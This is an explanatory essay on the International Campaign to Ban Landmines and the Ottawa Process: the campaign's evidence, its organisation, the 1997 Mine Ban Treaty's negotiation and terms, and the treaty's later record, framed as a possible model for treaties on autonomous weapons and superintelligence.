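# The International Campaign to Ban Landmines and the Ottawa Process as a model for AI treaties

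## Why did campaigners want to ban landmines, and how did they organise?

The International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL) is a coalition of non-governmental organisations that launched in October 1992 to abolish one weapon, the anti-personnel mine. These mines explode when a person steps on, touches or comes near them. Five years later, in Ottawa, more than 120 governments signed the Mine Ban Treaty, which bans their use, production, stockpiling and transfer. The governments had negotiated it in about a year, through what diplomats call the Ottawa Process, outside the United Nations forum where any one state could block agreement. The United States, Russia and China stayed out of the treaty.

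The Norwegian Nobel Committee (1997) split that year's Peace Prize between the ICBL and its coordinator, Jody Williams, and wrote that the work could prove decisive for disarmament as "a model for similar processes in the future". Some campaigners have since tried to follow that model to get a treaty on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. Others want a treaty on superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. How far the model applies to these treaties depends a good deal on what sort of weapon the landmine was and what campaigners could prove about it.

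### The weapon and its victims

Landmines are set off by their victims, whereas most weapons have to be aimed and fired. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which treats the war-wounded and promotes the laws of war, commissioned a study of them from Patrick Blagden, a retired British brigadier who had advised the UN on mine clearance. According to the study, *Anti-personnel Landmines Friend or Foe?* (1996), an anti-personnel mine holds 10 to 250 grams of explosive and goes off under 5 to 50 kilograms of pressure, so a small child weighs enough to trigger many of them. An anti-tank mine needs 100 kilograms or more. Blast mines lie on or just under the ground and explode underfoot. Fragmentation mines usually have a tripwire and throw metal over a wide area. In one variant, a small charge first lifts the mine to stomach height. Plastic casings, common since the 1950s and 1960s,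 make some models almost invisible to a metal detector. Mines from the Second World War were still injuring people in Libya and Europe fifty years later.

Armies found landmines useful. Commanders laid belts of mines to slow an attack and steer it into ground where artillery and tanks could hit it. They placed anti-personnel mines among the anti-tank mines so that enemy soldiers could not easily remove the anti-tank mines by hand. A mine that maimed a soldier also left the enemy with a casualty to carry and nurse, which was the designers' intention according to a later medical paper, *Injury profile suffered by targets of antipersonnel improvised explosive devices*. These mines cost about $3 each. The risk to civilians also looked manageable on paper, because NATO rules required armies to fence, mark, record and map their minefields.

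In the civil wars of the 1970s and 1980s, few fighters did any of that. Guerrillas and government troops in Cambodia, Angola and Mozambique laid mines on farmland and paths, sometimes to target civilians. In Cambodia, the Khmer Rouge mined villagers' land and then "leased" it back to them for most of the crop. The mines stayed live after the fighting stopped. Williams called the mine an "eternal sentry" in a speech in Oslo in December 1997, reprinted in RFK Human Rights' *Protection from landmines and non-violence*. She argued that a commander might justify using a mine on the day of the battle, but it goes on taking victims after the peace.

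Doctors and aid workers were the first to see what landmines did to people. The treaty's secretariat describes a study of mine injuries treated in 1989 and 1990 at ICRC hospitals near the Thai-Cambodian and Afghan-Pakistani borders (Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention Implementation Support Unit, *Commemorating the 20th Anniversary of the Negotiation, Adoption and Signing*, 2017). These patients needed far more operations and blood than people hurt by most other weapons, stayed in hospital longer, and then needed artificial limbs for life. Robin Coupland and Adriaan Korver, working for the ICRC, reviewed 754 cases from two hospitals and sorted the injuries into three patterns: those of people who had stepped on a blast mine, people hit by fragments from farther away, and people who had been handling a mine.

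In September 1991 two American groups, Human Rights Watch and Physicians for Human Rights, took the landmine issue from medicine into politics with a joint report, *The Coward's War*. It documented mine use by every faction in Cambodia. Some 35,000 Cambodians had lost limbs to mines. Twenty years after the campaign won the Nobel Peace Prize, Physicians for Human Rights recalled that one Cambodian in 236 had a mine injury. The organisation's *Where We Work* credits the 1991 report with the first call for a comprehensive ban.

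### The numbers

The global figures were much less reliable than the hospital figures. The ICRC study quoted a US State Department estimate of 84 million uncleared mines in 64 countries, and some 2,000 victims a month, of whom about 900 died. UN teams removed about 85,000 mines in 1994, while soldiers and guerrillas laid an estimated 2 to 5 million new ones. The UN projected that clearing the existing mines at the 1994 pace would take 1,100 years and $33 billion. The Norwegian Nobel Committee put the number in the ground at "probably over one hundred million".

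Nobody had a reliable count of the world's landmines. Landmine Monitor's *Humanitarian Mine Action* (1999), from the ICBL's own research project, describes how early guesses of anywhere from 60 to 200 million entered official documents and were repeated until they were accepted as fact. Experts had expected about 7 million mines in Kuwait after the Gulf War, but clearance teams found 1.7 million. The estimate for Egypt fell from 23 million to perhaps 2 million once surveyors realised that the larger figure apparently counted every kind of munition as a mine. Other estimates were too low. Human Rights Watch (1999) reported more than 250 million mines in the world's stockpiles, against a customary estimate of 100 million. The Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *How many mines are planted in the ground?* (2019) still gives no total for mines in the ground, because there is no credible estimate.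 Casualty totals were also unreliable. *Landmine injuries at the Emergency Management Center in Erbil, Iraq* gives the usual range as 15,000 to 25,000 victims a year and adds that nobody systematically collected reliable data.

The inflated estimate of 100 million landmines matters less than one might expect, because even a few mines can keep people off their land. In 1996 a demining charity, Norwegian People's Aid, spent three months clearing a village in Mozambique that all 10,000 or so inhabitants had abandoned, and found four mines. Chris Giannou, medical coordinator of the ICRC's campaign for a ban, called the 100 million a fiction in *Antipersonnel landmines* (1997) and the true number "of little consequence", because a field that might be mined grows no food whether it holds ten mines or ten million. The inflated count did mislead people by suggesting that clearance would take 1,100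 years, which made the job sound hopeless when it wasn't.

### A coalition without an office

Six organisations founded the ICBL in October 1992: Handicap International, Human Rights Watch, Medico International, the Mines Advisory Group, Physicians for Human Rights and the Vietnam Veterans of America Foundation. Several of them already worked with mines or the people mines had injured. In *A Global Ban on Landmines*, Williams (1997) told the treaty's signatories that the campaign had come from deminers and "the people putting limbs on the victims", who had concluded that they would never catch up unless the weapon was eliminated. Williams had protested against the Vietnam War before she became the campaign's coordinator. She had also run a programme that brought wounded Salvadoran children to the United States for treatment, according to the Canadian Museum for Human Rights' *Jody Williams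 and the campaign to ban landmines*.

In their joint call, the founders made one political demand, an end to the use, production, trade and stockpiling of anti-personnel mines. They also asked for more money for mine clearance and for victims. Groups could support these aims whatever else they worked on, and children's charities, churches, veterans and arms-control groups signed up. By the end of 1997 the coalition had more than 1,000 member organisations in some 60 countries.

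In *The International Campaign to Ban Landmines*, the best insider's account, Williams (1999) lists the campaign's loose structure first among its strengths. The founders deliberately gave it no secretariat or central office, so that each member would have to find its own part in the work or contribute nothing. Members met regularly to agree on strategy and on a plan of steps they thought achievable, but each national campaign chose the work that suited its mandate and its country's politics.

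A constant flow of information held the campaign together. A campaigner lobbying one ministry could report what other governments had just conceded, and the ICBL often heard of developments before governments did, so diplomats came to it for news. In its early years the campaign relied on fax and telephone. By the late 1990s journalists and admirers were crediting e-mail for all this, which Williams calls "something of a mythology". The fax helped partly because it was new, so people treated faxes as more urgent than letters. Members did not finish switching to e-mail until well into 1996, and even then they used it mostly among themselves and won over officials by travelling to meet them.

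Williams was not a neutral observer, and the essay makes the coalition sound less hierarchical than it probably was. *How (not) to stop the killer robots* (Rosert and Sauer, 2020), in which two German political scientists compare weapons campaigns, credits Human Rights Watch in particular with professionalising the campaign and providing money and access to decision-makers. The ICRC also supported a ban from February 1994. In 1995 it began its first public advertising campaign of this kind, with a potential audience of over 700 million people, according to *The Banning of Anti-personnel Landmines*.

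### Changing the subject

At the start of the 1990s, most governments regarded the anti-personnel mine as a lawful, defensive and useful weapon. *(Re)presenting landmines from protector to enemy* (de Larrinaga and Turenne Sjolander, 1998) argues that the campaign's success depended on redefining the mine as a humanitarian problem. Campaigners used hospital studies as evidence of what mines did and photographs to show the victims. They also tallied the farmland lost and the lifelong care survivors needed. To give mines the same stigma as nuclear and chemical arms, they compared the weapons directly, as when Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (1993) called mines "weapons of mass destruction in slow motion".

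The remaining objection came from generals, who said armies needed mines. At an ICRC meeting in January 1994, military experts had agreed unanimously that the mine was legitimate and had no known substitute. Blagden could find no systematic study behind this belief, so he examined 26 conflicts since 1940. He found that anti-personnel mines had not played a major role in the outcome of any of them. Armies had rarely followed their own rules on marking and mapping minefields, which had caused casualties among the side that laid them and restricted its movement. A second group of officers met in February 1996 and unanimously endorsed a ban. By August 1997, 55 officers from 19 countries had endorsed one.

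The study deserves some caution because the ICRC had come out for a ban two years before publishing it, and Blagden had only open sources. Two panels reached unanimous but opposite conclusions, which suggests that the choice of officers mattered. Deciding the outcome of a war is also a very demanding test for a single weapon, and Blagden did allow that mines had marginal tactical value in some conditions. Still, the armies had no research of their own to counter the study, and defence ministries could no longer call mines indispensable without argument. The ICRC's *Do anti-personnel mines still have military utility in modern warfare?* (2025) returns to the question because several states have reconsidered their commitment to the treaty.

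Campaigners pressed governments one at a time. They started with exports, since most of the worst-mined countries had not made the mines in their soil. The United States suspended exports in 1992 and France followed in 1993. At the UN in 1994, President Clinton called for the eventual elimination of anti-personnel mines, and in 1995 Belgium became the first state to ban them by law. Each national measure made the governments still resisting a ban look worse. The ICBL also published lists to praise governments that supported a ban and shame those that resisted it.

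Rosert and Sauer, drawing on de Larrinaga and Turenne Sjolander, report the serious criticism that campaigners presented civilians as the likeliest victims "despite data to the contrary". The best reply comes from Giannou, a member of the movement, who partly agreed and listed "Most victims are civilians" as a fiction. Giannou wrote that most mine victims are soldiers during most wars, but that afterwards nearly all are civilians and deminers. Later figures also vary by time and place. In Colombia, *The Story They Tell* reports that soldiers and police have made up 59.5 per cent of victims since 1990, but that civilians have made up about 60 per cent each year since 2019. Worldwide, the ICRC reports that civilians make up 84 per cent of recorded casualties where the victim's status was known, though that count includes other explosives left over from war.

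The slogans therefore deserve the criticism, but it does less to weaken the case for a ban, which never depended on most victims being civilians. ICBL-CMC's *Why the Ban on Landmines?* (2022) restates the argument that a mine explodes whether a soldier or a civilian steps on it, and that no redesign or rule about its use will change this.

### The veto in Geneva

A UN treaty, the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), already regulated mines. Its second protocol required armies to direct mines only at military targets, take feasible precautions to protect civilians and record the minefields they had planned in advance. But the protocol did not cover civil wars, where fighters laid most mines. It also did not ban undetectable mines or make anyone clearly responsible for clearance.

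In 1993 France asked for a conference to review the convention. CCW members adopt texts by consensus, so any participating state can veto one. Delegates met in the autumn of 1995, in January 1996 and that spring. According to the ICRC study, many states argued either that their mines already complied with the protocol or that the protocol should be changed to allow them. China reportedly resisted putting enough metal in blast mines for a detector to find them. The ICBL could address the preparatory meetings, but at the conference campaigners could speak only as members of a government's delegation.

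States could still agree to a ban by consensus. In October 1995 the same conference prohibited blinding laser weapons, after the United States had dropped its opposition. But armies had barely begun to use those lasers, whereas nearly all armies owned mines.

The conference closed on 3 May 1996 with an amended protocol that applied to civil wars, outlawed undetectable anti-personnel mines, and put tighter limits on "dumb" mines than on "smart" ones, which destroy or deactivate themselves after a time. Blagden had already explained that smart mines would not solve the problem because their self-destruct and deactivation devices can fail, the mines are as dangerous as any other while active, and armies in a long war will lay them repeatedly. States could still use, make and sell anti-personnel mines. Maslen and Herby (1998), in *An international ban on anti-personnel mines*, explain that the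 protocol's definition covered mines "primarily" designed to be set off by a person, and that the ICRC and the ICBL wanted that ambiguous word removed. In July, a magazine article, Jaksic (1996), *Anti-landmines Campaign*, carried the headline "Not Much Success So Far!"

By then, though, more than 40 governments supported a total ban, and the ICBL had asked them to identify themselves as a bloc. They met with campaigners in Geneva several times that spring, alongside the official talks. Williams remembers the first meetings as tentative, with some campaigners worried that governments would "hijack" the process and water down the ban. At the third meeting, on the day the review conference closed, Canada offered to host a conference in October where governments that already wanted a ban could work out how to get one.

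## How did the Ottawa Process produce a treaty in fourteen months?

Fifty governments, including the United States, France, Britain and Japan, came to Ottawa on 3 October 1996 as full participants. Another 24, including Russia, India and Israel, came as observers. After three days the fifty agreed on a declaration that called for a legally binding ban as early as possible. Lloyd Axworthy, Canada's foreign minister, then ended his closing speech by inviting every government to return to Ottawa before the end of 1997 to sign a treaty.

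The ICBL, the UN Secretary-General and the president of the ICRC backed the invitation immediately. The governments in the room had not expected it, and the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention Implementation Support Unit records that the speech shocked some delegates. Only about 50 states publicly supported a ban at that point, and most diplomats thought the protocol agreed in Geneva in May was the strictest deal available. According to the Unit, Axworthy said in 2017 that it had been "a well thought out strategy". It was still a gamble, because Canada had set a date for signing a treaty that nobody had begun to negotiate.

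### Austria's draft

The Austrian delegation had brought a draft treaty to Ottawa. According to *Convention on the Prohibition of the Use, Stockpiling, Production and Transfer* (Casey-Maslen, 2010), they mentioned it in their remarks but did not formally circulate it. They went over it informally with Canadian and Swiss diplomats and a few outside organisations at the Quakers' UN office in Geneva. In November, Austria's embassies sent it to governments around the world. The draft drew on the CCW and the 1992 treaty banning chemical weapons.

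This was the first of three procedural choices that shaped the result. Austria, a committed supporter of the ban, had written a complete text, so governments that wanted exceptions had to propose them and find allies. It also kept control of the drafting, and issued a second version on 14 March 1997 and a third on 14 May. It consulted a core group that initially also included Belgium, Canada, Ireland, Mexico, the Netherlands, Norway, the Philippines, South Africa and Switzerland. Several were middle powers, states with diplomatic weight that are not superpowers, and none was a permanent member of the UN Security Council.

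The UN General Assembly gave the effort some political support on 10 December 1996, when it urged states to "pursue vigorously" a binding ban. Maslen and Herby, who were on the ICRC's delegation in Oslo, give the vote as 157 to none with 10 abstentions, while Casey-Maslen gives 155 to none. The United States had introduced the resolution, backed by 84 states, according to the United Nations' *Text Among 18 Draft Resolutions, 1 Draft Decision, On Disarmament, International Security* (1996). Its representative called the matter urgent but acknowledged that some states worried about their borders or demilitarised zones, concerns that came up again in Oslo.

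Representatives of 111 governments discussed the Austrian draft in Vienna from 12 to 14 February 1997. They split about evenly over whether to keep the word "primarily" in the definition of an anti-personnel mine, which came from the CCW. The ICRC feared that a government could claim some other "primary" purpose for what was plainly an anti-personnel mine. More states came to agree after the meeting, and Austria removed the word in its March draft.

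### Inspections and missing powers

Supporters of the ban disagreed about how to check that states were obeying it. Germany and some other governments saw the ban as a disarmament treaty with consequences for national security, and they wanted checks like those in earlier arms-control agreements. Germany drafted a paper of options for verification and held a meeting on this question alone in Bonn on 24 and 25 April, which 121 countries attended. Uruguay later warned that without effective verification the treaty would merely express good intentions.

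Mexico led the opposition and at first wanted no verification at all. It argued that treaties on the conduct of war traditionally had no inspectors, and that verification would be impractical. In *Stage Three Of The Ottawa Process*, a detailed report from the Oslo conference, Velin (1997) cites an unnamed senior diplomat on the practical problem. The diplomat said that mines need no large factory, are easy to smuggle, and can be stockpiled in places where a nuclear missile would be far harder to hide. Norway, Sweden and Switzerland thought that detailed inspections might also discourage states from joining. Saint Lucia, speaking for the Organization of American States, pointed out that Central American governments were eager to share information because they wanted help with clearing their mines. Saint Lucia thought this would work better than trying to catch cheats.

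The ICRC wanted as much verification as states would accept, and suggested an independent body to investigate credible reports of mine use. But it urged governments not to let verification delay the ban. Its delegates argued in Vienna that states had very largely respected earlier bans on particular weapons, even though those treaties had no verification provisions.

That history is more mixed than the ICRC suggested. Italy used poison gas in Ethiopia in the 1930s and Iraq used it against Iran in the 1980s, although both had joined the 1925 protocol against it. The proposal to concentrate on use still made sense for landmines, because mines do their harm once they are laid. Laying them also tends to leave casualties that doctors and journalists can find, whereas an illegal stockpile may leave no trace.

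The compromise became the longest article in the treaty. A state that suspects another of cheating can send it a request for clarification through the UN Secretary-General, and the other state has 28 days to answer. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the matter goes to a meeting of the states parties, the countries legally bound by the treaty. They can send a fact-finding mission by majority vote. The mission gives at least 72 hours' notice, and the suspected state must let it in for up to 14 days. The negotiators deliberately wrote "requested" state rather than "inspected" state. One senior source complained to Velin that the arrangement was so loose that it set a bad precedent.

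The other dispute was whether to go ahead without the big military powers. Australia worried that the result would be a "permanent partial solution". *The Ottawa Landmine Treaty*, an Arms Control Association analysis from the autumn of 1997, reports the best figures supporting this objection. Nearly three quarters of the expected signatories had no landmine problem. American officials also noted that more than half of the 61 members of the Conference on Disarmament, the standing negotiating body in Geneva, had not committed to signing. They estimated that those countries accounted for at least half of the world's past activity with anti-personnel mines.

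The ICRC answered that no major treaty on the conduct of war had ever started with every state as a member. Some states took decades to ratify the 1925 gas protocol, and two major powers voted against the 1899 ban on dum-dum bullets, which expand inside the body. Most countries still came to observe both. The ICRC argued that a treaty with even a few members would do some good and would encourage others to join.

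Nobody could test this prediction in 1997, but the ICRC had the better argument for two reasons. First, the expected signatories included Angola, Bosnia, Cambodia and Mozambique, where a ban and a duty to clear mines could help whatever Russia or China did. Second, the Conference on Disarmament worked by consensus. Its members blocked one another through the spring and summer of 1997 and could not agree even to take up the issue of mines, so the likely alternative to a partial treaty was no treaty.

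### Who could vote

In Brussels, from 24 to 27 June, Belgium asked governments to commit themselves to a declaration that endorsed a comprehensive ban, sent Austria's draft to a negotiating conference in Oslo and repeated the goal of signing in Ottawa by the end of the year. Belgium had circulated the text well in advance. The Conference on Disarmament's *Letter dated 9 July 1997 addressed to the Secretariat* (1997) reproduces the Belgian hosts' report, which shows that they would have considered 45 endorsements credible. Of the about 155 states attending, 97 endorsed the declaration.

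Norway, the host in Oslo, then limited full participation, including the vote, to states that had endorsed the Brussels Declaration. All other states could attend only as observers, the same status as the ICRC and the ICBL. Norway's rules also let the conference decide by a two-thirds majority when it could not reach consensus. Norway took this rule from the conference that had added two protocols to the Geneva Conventions in 1977. Maslen and Herby therefore describe the Ottawa Process as a return to tradition and the CCW's consensus rule as the departure from it.

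Because of these two choices, blocking a proposal in Oslo would have taken 31 opposing votes if every full participant voted. ICRC's *Banning Anti-Personnel Mines* (1998) counts 91 full participants and 38 observer states. Two thirds of 91 is 60.67, so a proposal needed 61 votes. (Velin counted 90 full participants, which also gives 31.) In the CCW, one state could block a text that every other state wanted.

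Restricting the vote to full participants probably mattered as much as the two-thirds rule. If the 38 observers, who included Russia, India and Pakistan, had also voted, there would have been 129 voters, and 44 of them could have blocked the ban. The observers would have needed only six full participants to join them. Not all the observers opposed the ban, and some signed the treaty within months, but the outcome would have been much less certain.

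The threshold also protected the draft, since anyone who wanted to weaken it needed 61 votes too. Velin writes that the African states, about a third of the participants, were numerous enough to block concessions to the United States. The participant list has 26 of them, so in a full vote they would have needed five allies to block a change, and they could easily have found them.

The conference never held a vote. Its chair, the South African ambassador Jacob Selebi, and the delegates assisting him could judge what the majority wanted and move on. Delegates who knew they would lose a vote had little reason to ask for one.

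### What the United States wanted

The United States was not among the 97 states that endorsed the declaration in Brussels. On 18 August it announced that it would negotiate in Oslo after all. The conference opened on 1 September and drew intense press coverage. Diana, Princess of Wales, who had campaigned for mine victims, had died in a car crash the day before. Delegates proposed at least 57 amendments, but the American ones got most of the attention.

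The American delegation, with Korea in mind, asked for an exception for forces serving under a UN command that had concluded an armistice. President Clinton later argued that 37,000 American troops and their South Korean allies faced a million North Koreans only 27 miles from Seoul. Mines would slow an attack until reinforcements came, and they lay in a demilitarised zone without villages or civilians. This was a much better case than most armies could make for their mines, and delegates discussed it at length. But the proposed ban had no exceptions, and other governments had hard cases too. One state, apparently Venezuela, wanted to keep the right to use mines in exceptional circumstances, and the other participants rejected that as fatal to the treaty.

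Some American anti-tank weapons are "mixed systems", which scatter anti-tank mines together with anti-personnel mines that protect them. The draft treaty already allowed anti-tank mines with anti-handling devices, which go off when someone tampers with the mine. These devices had to be part of the mine, linked or attached to it, or placed under it. The Americans proposed adding "or near", so that their separate anti-personnel mines would count as anti-handling devices. One negotiator told Velin that this was like "painting the word 'dog' on the side of a cow". Delegates also asked how close a device had to be to count as "near".

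Clinton complained that the treaty allowed other countries' anti-tank systems and banned America's. The complaint had some merit, because an anti-handling device, which explodes when someone disturbs an anti-tank mine, can also kill a civilian. But a person has to interfere with the mine to set off the device, whereas the American mines could kill someone who merely walked past.

When the Korean exception failed, the American delegation asked for nine years before certain duties would apply, which would have let it keep its mines in Korea. Japan also wanted a grace period, and delegates considered one that any state could use. Canada's prime minister, Jean Chrétien, phoned Clinton to discuss dropping every American demand except a long deferral. The ICBL and the firmest supporters of the ban denounced the idea. The Americans did not think the version under discussion would allow them to join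 early, and the delegates dropped it.

The conference also turned down an American request to exempt mines that one country stores on another's territory. Australia, Germany and Spain would have accepted some of the American demands, but most participants saw little to gain. Delegates told Velin that Russia and China would not sign any clear ban in the foreseeable future, however much the conference weakened the text to satisfy the United States. Concessions would therefore have added at most one more major power, the United States, and close observers doubted that it was ready to sign.

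On 16 September the United States asked for a 24-hour suspension to look for support, and the conference agreed (ICRC, *Oslo Diplomatic Conference on an international total ban on anti-personnel landmines*, 1997). The next day Eric Newsom, the head of the US delegation, said that it had found no support for its positions on Korea and exempt mines (RFE/RL, 1997). The conference agreed on the text that day and formally adopted it on 18 September. Clinton announced that the United States would not sign, saying that the treaty lacked an adequate transition period and would ban anti-tank systems that protected American soldiers. Axworthy said that the pro-ban states "were not prepared to pay any price" for American participation. In Oslo the United States could not hold up the text until it got what it wanted, as it could have in the CCW.

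### What the treaty requires

States parties promise "never under any circumstances" to use, develop, produce, acquire, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines, or to help anyone else do so. Maslen and Herby trace how the other main terms changed during the negotiation:

| Term | Austria's first draft (November 1996) | Final treaty (September 1997) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Definition | Mines "primarily designed" to be set off by a person | Mines "designed" to be set off by a person |
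| Destroying stockpiles | 1 year, with a possible extra year | 4 years |
| Clearing mined areas | 5 years, with a possible extra 2 | 10 years, with renewable extensions of up to 10 years |
| Reservations | None | None |
| Ratifications needed | 40 | 40 |
| Withdrawal | 90 days' notice, if extraordinary events threatened a state's supreme interests | 6 months' notice, but no exit during an armed conflict |

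The deadlines run from the day the treaty enters into force for each state. They were lengthened because several states called the first ones unrealistically short. Clearing the worst-mined countries could take decades, and their governments had to be able to join without fearing that mines still in the ground would put them in breach. Some governments wanted no fixed date for clearance. The ICRC proposed keeping the ten-year deadline and letting states apply for more time, so that each application would show how much work remained and how much help the country needed. A majority of the states parties voting must approve an extension.

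States may keep a few mines to train deminers, but only "the minimum number absolutely necessary". Several governments said they took this to mean one or two thousand, and nobody objected. Each state must report its stockpiles, mined areas and progress within 180 days, and then every year. States "in a position to do so" must help others with clearance, stockpile destruction and care for victims, but each government decides how much it can give. Unusually, some campaigners negotiated the article on this help on behalf of governments, because Australia, Austria, Canada and the Netherlands each had someone from a non-governmental organisation on their delegation.

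Colombia and the ICBL had hoped that the treaty would explicitly bind rebel groups, which do not sign treaties. Instead, the treaty requires governments to prevent and punish violations by anyone on their territory, which in theory covers insurgents.

A reservation is a statement that exempts a state from part of a treaty it is joining. Several governments in Oslo tried and failed to weaken or delete the article forbidding reservations. States could still declare how they understood their duties. Canada declared that its soldiers would not break the treaty just by taking part in operations with a non-member's forces that used mines. Australia and Poland later made similar declarations, which made it easier for them to fight alongside the United States.

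The threshold of 40 ratifications was a compromise. The ICRC noted that the 1949 Geneva Conventions had needed only two, while some governments thought that giving up mines was risky enough to require more than 40.

The withdrawal clause took a good deal of negotiation. Some governments wanted no right to leave, because a state would be most tempted to use it in wartime, when the ban mattered most. Mexico proposed a solution borrowed from one of the 1977 protocols. A withdrawing state gives six months' notice and explains its reasons, but if it is in an armed conflict when the six months end, it remains bound until the conflict is over. A government that fears a war can therefore still leave in time, as five European states have recently done. Ukraine, which was already at war, instead declared the treaty suspended from July 2025, according to the entry for the *Convention on the Prohibition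 of the Use, Stockpiling, Production and Transfer* in Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database.

### The signing

Governments returned to Ottawa on 3 December 1997, fourteen months after Axworthy's speech. There, 121 states signed the treaty, 82 on 3 December and 39 on 4 December, according to the signature dates in the Verdragenbank list. Kenya became the 122nd on 5 December, after the treaty had moved to UN headquarters in New York. Many sources, including Casey-Maslen and The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Ottawa Treaty*, incorrectly report that 122 states signed in Ottawa.

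Canada, Ireland and Mauritius ratified on the first day. The fortieth ratification came in September 1998, and the treaty entered into force on 1 March 1999, faster than any earlier multilateral arms treaty, according to the ICRC.

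## Has the ban worked without the major military powers?

The treaty requires its members to report on their own compliance and does not provide for routine inspections. The ICBL took on much of the work of checking them. It set up Landmine Monitor in June 1998, nine months before the treaty entered into force, and has published a report every year since. The researchers gather public information, from official declarations to social media posts, and sometimes make field visits. The ICBL's *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025) describes the project as the treaty's "de facto monitoring regime" but not as a formal inspectorate. The researchers cannot enter arms depots or compel governments to answer questions.

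The ICBL's Landmine Monitor can contradict a government's official declaration. In April 2025 Ukraine, a state party, declared that it did not produce anti-personnel mines, but the Monitor found Ukrainian groups raising money online to 3D-print 10,000 of them for drones to drop. The Monitor could not establish how widely Ukrainian forces had used such mines. It also could not settle a dispute between Thailand and Cambodia, both members of the treaty. After mines injured Thai soldiers on the Cambodian border in July 2025, Thailand accused Cambodia of laying new ones, and Cambodia denied it. The ICBL also campaigns for the treaty, which is a reason to treat its legal and military arguments with more caution than its counts.

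### What the members have done

Membership peaked at 166 states in 2025. Five European states have since left and Lebanon has joined, bringing the total to 162, according to *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026) by MAG, a demining charity that helped found the ICBL. The 35 states outside the treaty include the United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan and both Koreas.

Members have done best at destroying their stockpiles. The ICBL's *Landmine Monitor 2025 Major Findings* (2025) reports that 94 states have finished doing so, destroying more than 55 million mines, or roughly a fifth of the 250 million that Human Rights Watch counted in the world's arsenals in 1999. Greece and Ukraine missed their deadlines of 2008 and 2010 and still have stocks. Some members have also stretched the exception that lets them keep mines for training. Bangladesh and Finland had each kept more than 12,000,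 although governments at the Oslo negotiations had talked of one or two thousand.

Clearance has gone much more slowly. In 2014 the members set a goal of finishing by 2025, and only five have finished since. Oman finished in 2025, the first to do so in five years, according to UN News (2025). Of the 32 countries that had clearance deadlines in late 2025, 26 had been working to finish for 20 years or more. Zimbabwe has asked for a sixth extension to its deadline.

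Members returned about 1,115 square kilometres of suspect land to use in 2024. For 80 per cent of it, surveyors concluded from interviews and records that deminers did not need to search the ground. Releasing this land is still useful, since fear alone can keep people off it. In 2025, deminers cleared 163 square kilometres and destroyed 115,000 anti-personnel mines, according to MAG's *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026).

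Mine clearance and related work also depend on the United States, which never joined the treaty. It was one of the three largest donors in 2024, and in 2025 it froze its funding across the whole sector.

### What the casualty count measures

Recorded casualties fell from around 9,000 in 1999 to below 4,000 a year by 2013, but have since risen. Teknisk Ukeblad's *Mørkt år for minerydding* (2026) reports that mines and other leftover explosives killed at least 1,955 people and injured 4,930 in 2025. Including a few victims whose fate is unknown, the total was 6,929, 10 per cent more than in 2024 and the highest since 2020. Common Dreams, citing the 2025 Monitor, gives a total of 165,724 casualties since 1999. That averages 6,374 a year over the 26 years to 2024, so 2025 was worse than an average year under the treaty.

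That looks like failure, but the count covers much more than the treaty does. It includes people hurt by anti-vehicle mines, leftover cluster munitions and other unexploded ordnance. The 2024 figures show how much this matters:

| Cause of casualties in 2024 | People killed or injured |
| --- | --- |
| Factory-made anti-personnel mines | 1,540 |
| Improvised mines | 2,077 |
| Everything else, or cause unknown | 2,662 |
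| Total | 6,279 |

The treaty bans improvised mines that a person can set off, but armed groups, which cannot join the treaty, lay many of these mines, from the Sahel to Myanmar.

The total also depends on wars that the treaty does not control. Myanmar had 1,891 casualties in 2025 and Syria 1,602, according to an Associated Press report in The New Indian Express, *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). Together they account for half the world total, and neither country has joined the treaty. Syria's figure rose by more than 50 per cent, largely because civilians went home after the Assad government fell and the fighting died down, and many of them walked onto mined land.

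Casualty counts also depend on record-keeping. In June, the Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Preliminary Casualty Data* (2026) listed 745 casualties for Myanmar, and by November researchers had found more than twice as many.

Casualty registers cannot show how many people the 55 million destroyed mines would have hurt, so they cannot measure the treaty's effect. The closest figure to what the treaty bans is the number of casualties from factory-made anti-personnel mines. It tripled between 2020 and 2024 and is now the highest since 2011, which is bad news for the ban even after fully allowing for how the total is compiled.

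### Restraint outside the treaty

Supporters also claim that the ban restrains states that refused to join. In *Norms Without the Great Powers* (2017), the political scientist Adam Bower argues that a treaty most states accept changes what counts as normal conduct, so that states outside it have to justify themselves by its standard and often adjust their behaviour.

Production figures give some evidence that the ban has worked without the major military powers. More than 50 states once made anti-personnel mines, and about 40 have stopped. Most of those are treaty members and were required to stop, but Egypt, Israel, Nepal and the United States stopped without joining. The ICBL still lists 12 producers, all non-members. Of these, only India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea appear to be actively making or developing mines. The other eight, including China, have not promised to stop for good.

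Every year the UN General Assembly votes on a resolution urging all states to join the treaty. Votes in favour rose from 142 in 1997 to 173 in 2024, while abstentions fell from 18 to 14. Six non-members, including India, Pakistan and South Korea, said in 2024 that they supported the treaty's humanitarian aims but stayed out because of their security needs. A government gives up very little by voting in favour, though more than a dozen states did join after several years of doing so.

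The United States is the strongest evidence for Bower's argument. In June 2022 the Biden administration banned the production and export of anti-personnel mines. It also promised not to help anyone do anything outside the Korean Peninsula "that would be prohibited by the Ottawa Convention". The United States had walked away from the treaty, but it was now using it as a standard for its own policy, with the exception for Korea that it had failed to get in Oslo.

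The same administration departed from the policy in November 2024, when it announced that it was sending anti-personnel mines to Ukraine. It announced a second transfer in December. American production policy had already changed direction more than once. The Monitor took the United States off its list of producers in 2014, put it back in 2020 when the Trump administration rolled back the ban on production, and removed it again in 2022. The United States was still off the list in December 2025.

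Restraint in the mine trade is only limited evidence that the treaty has influenced countries outside it. The American moratorium on exports began in 1992, five years before the treaty existed, so the early campaign may have contributed to it but the treaty could not have. The 2024 transfers seem to have reversed that moratorium, and Iran has recently advertised anti-personnel mines for export.

A rival explanation is that armies stopped making mines because they no longer needed them. Latvia's commander, Leonīds Kalniņš, said in January 2024 that there were "far more efficient and modern weapon systems". He added that mines did little against mechanised infantry and that minefields would have to be watched day and night. If most armies think this way, a government can give up mines without losing much military capability and take credit for restraint.

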